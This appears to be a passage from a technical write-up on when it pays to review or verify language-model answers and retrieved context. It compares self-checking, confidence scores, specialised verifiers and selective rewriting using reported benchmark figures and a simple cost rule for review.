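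| Questions | Approach | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | First attempt, up to 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 |
| Competition mathematics | Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| Competition mathematics | Check 48% of answers | 76.3% | 7,104 |
| Competition mathematics | First attempt, up to 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 |
| School mathematics | First attempt, up to 4,096 tokens | 93.4% | 1,180 |
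| School mathematics | Check every answer | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| School mathematics | Check 3% of answers | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| School mathematics | First attempt, up to 8,192 tokens | 94.5% | 1,157 |
| Common sense | First attempt, up to 4,096 tokens | 76.5% | 2,234 |
| Common sense | Check every answer | 72.3% | 4,794 |
| Common sense | Most common of five answers | 78.4% | 11,343 |

On both sets of mathematics problems, a longer first attempt was about as accurate as selective checking and used fewer tokens. The model had reached its length limit on 45% of the competition problems, and much of the apparent benefit of checking came from finishing answers that had been cut off. This agrees with the results of Chen and colleagues on unreadable answers.

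### Does a second call tell the system anything new?

A model produces confidence scores as it answers, at almost no extra cost. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compared two of these scores with a second call in which the model judged its own answer. The experiments used five small models and multiple-choice questions. If the n tokens of an answer have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the scores are:

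- total score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ
- average score = total score / n

The paper converts these scores into probabilities over the answer options. For the second call, confidence is the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. The table shows how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.50 is chance:

| Model | Questions | Average score | Total score | Second call |
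|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Science | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Common misconceptions | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Phi-2 | Science | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Phi-2 | Common misconceptions | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Common misconceptions | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The second call added information on the science questions for Phi-2 and both Qwen models tested. On questions about misconceptions, the total score was usually better, and TinyLlama's second call was worse than chance. Using only the average score as the baseline would have made the second call look much more useful.

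Even on the science questions, the value of the second call depended on how many answers the system had to give. When Qwen2.5 7B gave only the most confident half of its answers, 12.1% were wrong using the second call and 14.8% using the total score. When it gave 80% of them, 27.1% were wrong using the second call and 23.5% using the total score, which doesn't need a second call. The comparison is slightly uneven because the total score sometimes also selected a different answer.

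### A small verifier or a large one?

A specialised verifier can do as well as a much larger general model if its task is narrow. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, tested this on generated context and measured the answer that followed. Their system works in three stages:

1. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them. A verifier removes any statement that the cited passages don't support.
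2. The model extracts evidence from each useful passage separately, and the verifier checks this too.
3. The model writes a final answer from the remaining statements and the original passages.

Llama 3 8B wrote the text. On 200 questions from ASQA, the researchers tried three verifiers: a model trained to judge whether one text supports another, Llama itself, and the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The citation score combines how fully the cited passages support the answer with how many of the citations are needed.

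| Verifier | Expected answers included | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised model | 36.9% | 80.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.0% | 79.2 |

The specialised verifier was about as large and as cheap to run as Llama, but gave better citations. DeepSeek-R1 cost much more and brought no clear benefit. The benchmark behind the citation score also uses a model to judge support, so the score may favour the specialised verifier. Like Vera, that verifier can't detect missing information.

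On the full set of 948 questions, removing the verifier lowered the citation score from 77.7 to 68.9, while the share of expected answers included stayed at 41.6%. The verifier would not be worth running if wrong answers are the only source of loss, but it could be if users rely on the citations.

### Reviewing only some contexts

Rearranging the decision rule gives the lowest error rate at which review pays:

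- e > (h + k/L) / (d + h)

Suppose review fixes half of the contexts that would lead to wrong answers (d = 0.50), spoils 3% of the rest (h = 0.03), and costs almost nothing compared with a wrong answer. Reviewing every context is then worthwhile only if more than 5.7% of them would lead to wrong answers (e > 0.057). Now suppose a cheap signal flags 20 of 100 contexts, including 8 of the 10 that would lead to wrong answers. Reviewing those 20 fixes four and spoils about 0.4, a net gain of 3.6 correct answers. Reviewing all 100 costs five times as much and gains only 2.3, because review spoils more of the 80 unflagged contexts than it fixes. These figures assume that d and h are the same for flagged and unflagged contexts.

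An unfinished answer is an obvious sign that a second pass may help. On the school mathematics problems, Dip and colleagues found that checking raised accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6% on the 38 answers cut off by the length limit, but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the other 1,281. A simple classifier that used facts such as answer length and whether the model had finished was nearly as good as trained language models at choosing which answers to check.

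*When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses another signal, disagreement between answers, to decide when to rewrite a mathematics problem. The model answers twice and stops if the answers agree. If they don't, it answers twice more. If those two answers also disagree, the model rewrites the problem more simply and answers the new version once.

With Qwen3 8B, rewriting raised accuracy from 33.3% to 68.3% on the competition problems where both pairs disagreed. Where the first pair agreed, rewriting lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.4%. The whole method scored 92.8% across all the competition problems, compared with 87.6% for a vote among six answers, and used about half as many tokens.

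The limit on answer length also explains part of this gain. Across seven mathematics tests, selective rewriting averaged 75.8% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per call, while a single answer with twice that limit averaged 76.2%. When every method had the longer limit, selective rewriting scored 83.8% and voting among six answers scored 79.6%, so a smaller advantage remained.

Using a second model only when the first model's answers disagree can save tokens, but it can also miss errors that the answers share. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small models answer each question four times and called a larger model only if the answers differed. On school mathematics problems, this reduced the extra tokens from 168% to 44% of the tokens used for the four answers. On a much harder exam, 46% of the unanimous answers were wrong,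 and the system checked none of them.

Agrawal and colleagues also calculated how reliable a reviewer must be to overturn a majority. With t and f again standing for the shares of correct and wrong answers that the reviewer accepts, the condition is:

- t / f > odds that the majority answer is right / odds that the other answer is right

In the researchers' development data, answers with three of the four votes were right 77.8% of the time and answers with one vote 9.7% of the time, so t / f had to be above about 32 to justify choosing a one-vote answer over a three-vote answer. The larger model's ratio was 47.5 on school mathematics, while the small models' ratio was only 1.6 when they checked their own answers. A reviewer that accepts 90% of correct fares and 30% of wrong ones has a ratio of 3, which would rarely justify overruling a fare that appears in three of four independent briefings.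 The researchers did not test whether the larger model would have done better by answering alone.

Selective review can also fail to beat no review. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026), rewriting every search query lowered result quality on a set of financial questions from 0.500 to 0.448. A classifier that tried to predict harmful rewrites did better than rewriting everything, but not significantly better than rewriting nothing. Even perfect predictions would have added only 0.03. A simpler policy, which rewrote queries only for the one collection where rewriting helped, did well.

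Checking whether a second pass is needed can itself add time. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) tested a system that kept checking, as it wrote, whether it needed to look something up. At settings where it seldom needed to look anything up, the checks added 16 to 17 seconds per question and improved accuracy by at most about two points. By contrast, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) checked only 3.4% of a coding agent's steps, which raised the share of problems solved from 75.5% to 77.2% and increased the total cost by 9%.

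For a travel briefing, ordinary code could trigger a review when it finds two different fares for the same ticket, a price without a source, or a condition from the request that the briefing never mentions. Whether a review is worthwhile also depends on the stakes, since a wrong fare can put the trip over budget, while a poor description of a district probably won't.

### Estimating e, d and h

The values from one task can be badly wrong for another. The results of Dip and colleagues give the following estimates for checking every answer, with the same model and the same instructions:

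| Questions | e | d | h | Change in correct answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 2,000 training problems | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.015 | +12.5 |
| Competition mathematics, 500 test problems | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.037 | +16.5 |
| School mathematics | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.013 | 0.0 |
| Common sense | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.078 | −4.2 |

A high error rate alone doesn't justify review. The model got more common-sense questions wrong than math training problems, but it could fix few of those errors and changed many right answers to wrong ones.

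To estimate the values for a new task, a developer can collect typical requests with known correct answers and run the answering model on each context before and after review. e is the share of answers that are wrong before review, d is the share of those that become right, and h is the share of right answers that become wrong. Some answers change even when the context stays the same, so the developer should also run the answering model twice on the unreviewed context and count how many answers change.

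The test has to be fairly large. Suppose that 40 of 400 contexts lead to wrong answers, and that review fixes 20 of them and spoils 11 of the other 360. Accuracy rises by 2.25 percentage points, but the 95% interval for that gain runs from about −0.5 to 5.0. It would take about 600 contexts for the interval around a gain of this size to exclude zero.

The values can also change once the system is in use, and reviewing only flagged contexts gives no information about the rest. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) addresses a similar problem in checking answers. A cheap verifier accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends the uncertain ones to a more expensive and reliable check. The system also sends a few accepted and rejected answers to that check at random, and gives more weight to results from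 answers that were less likely to be selected.

The same method would work for context. If a person checks a random 5% of the unflagged briefings and finds three that led to wrong plans, the best estimate is that 60 of all the unflagged briefings did. To keep d and h up to date, the system could also save the original version of some reviewed briefings and have the answering model use both versions.
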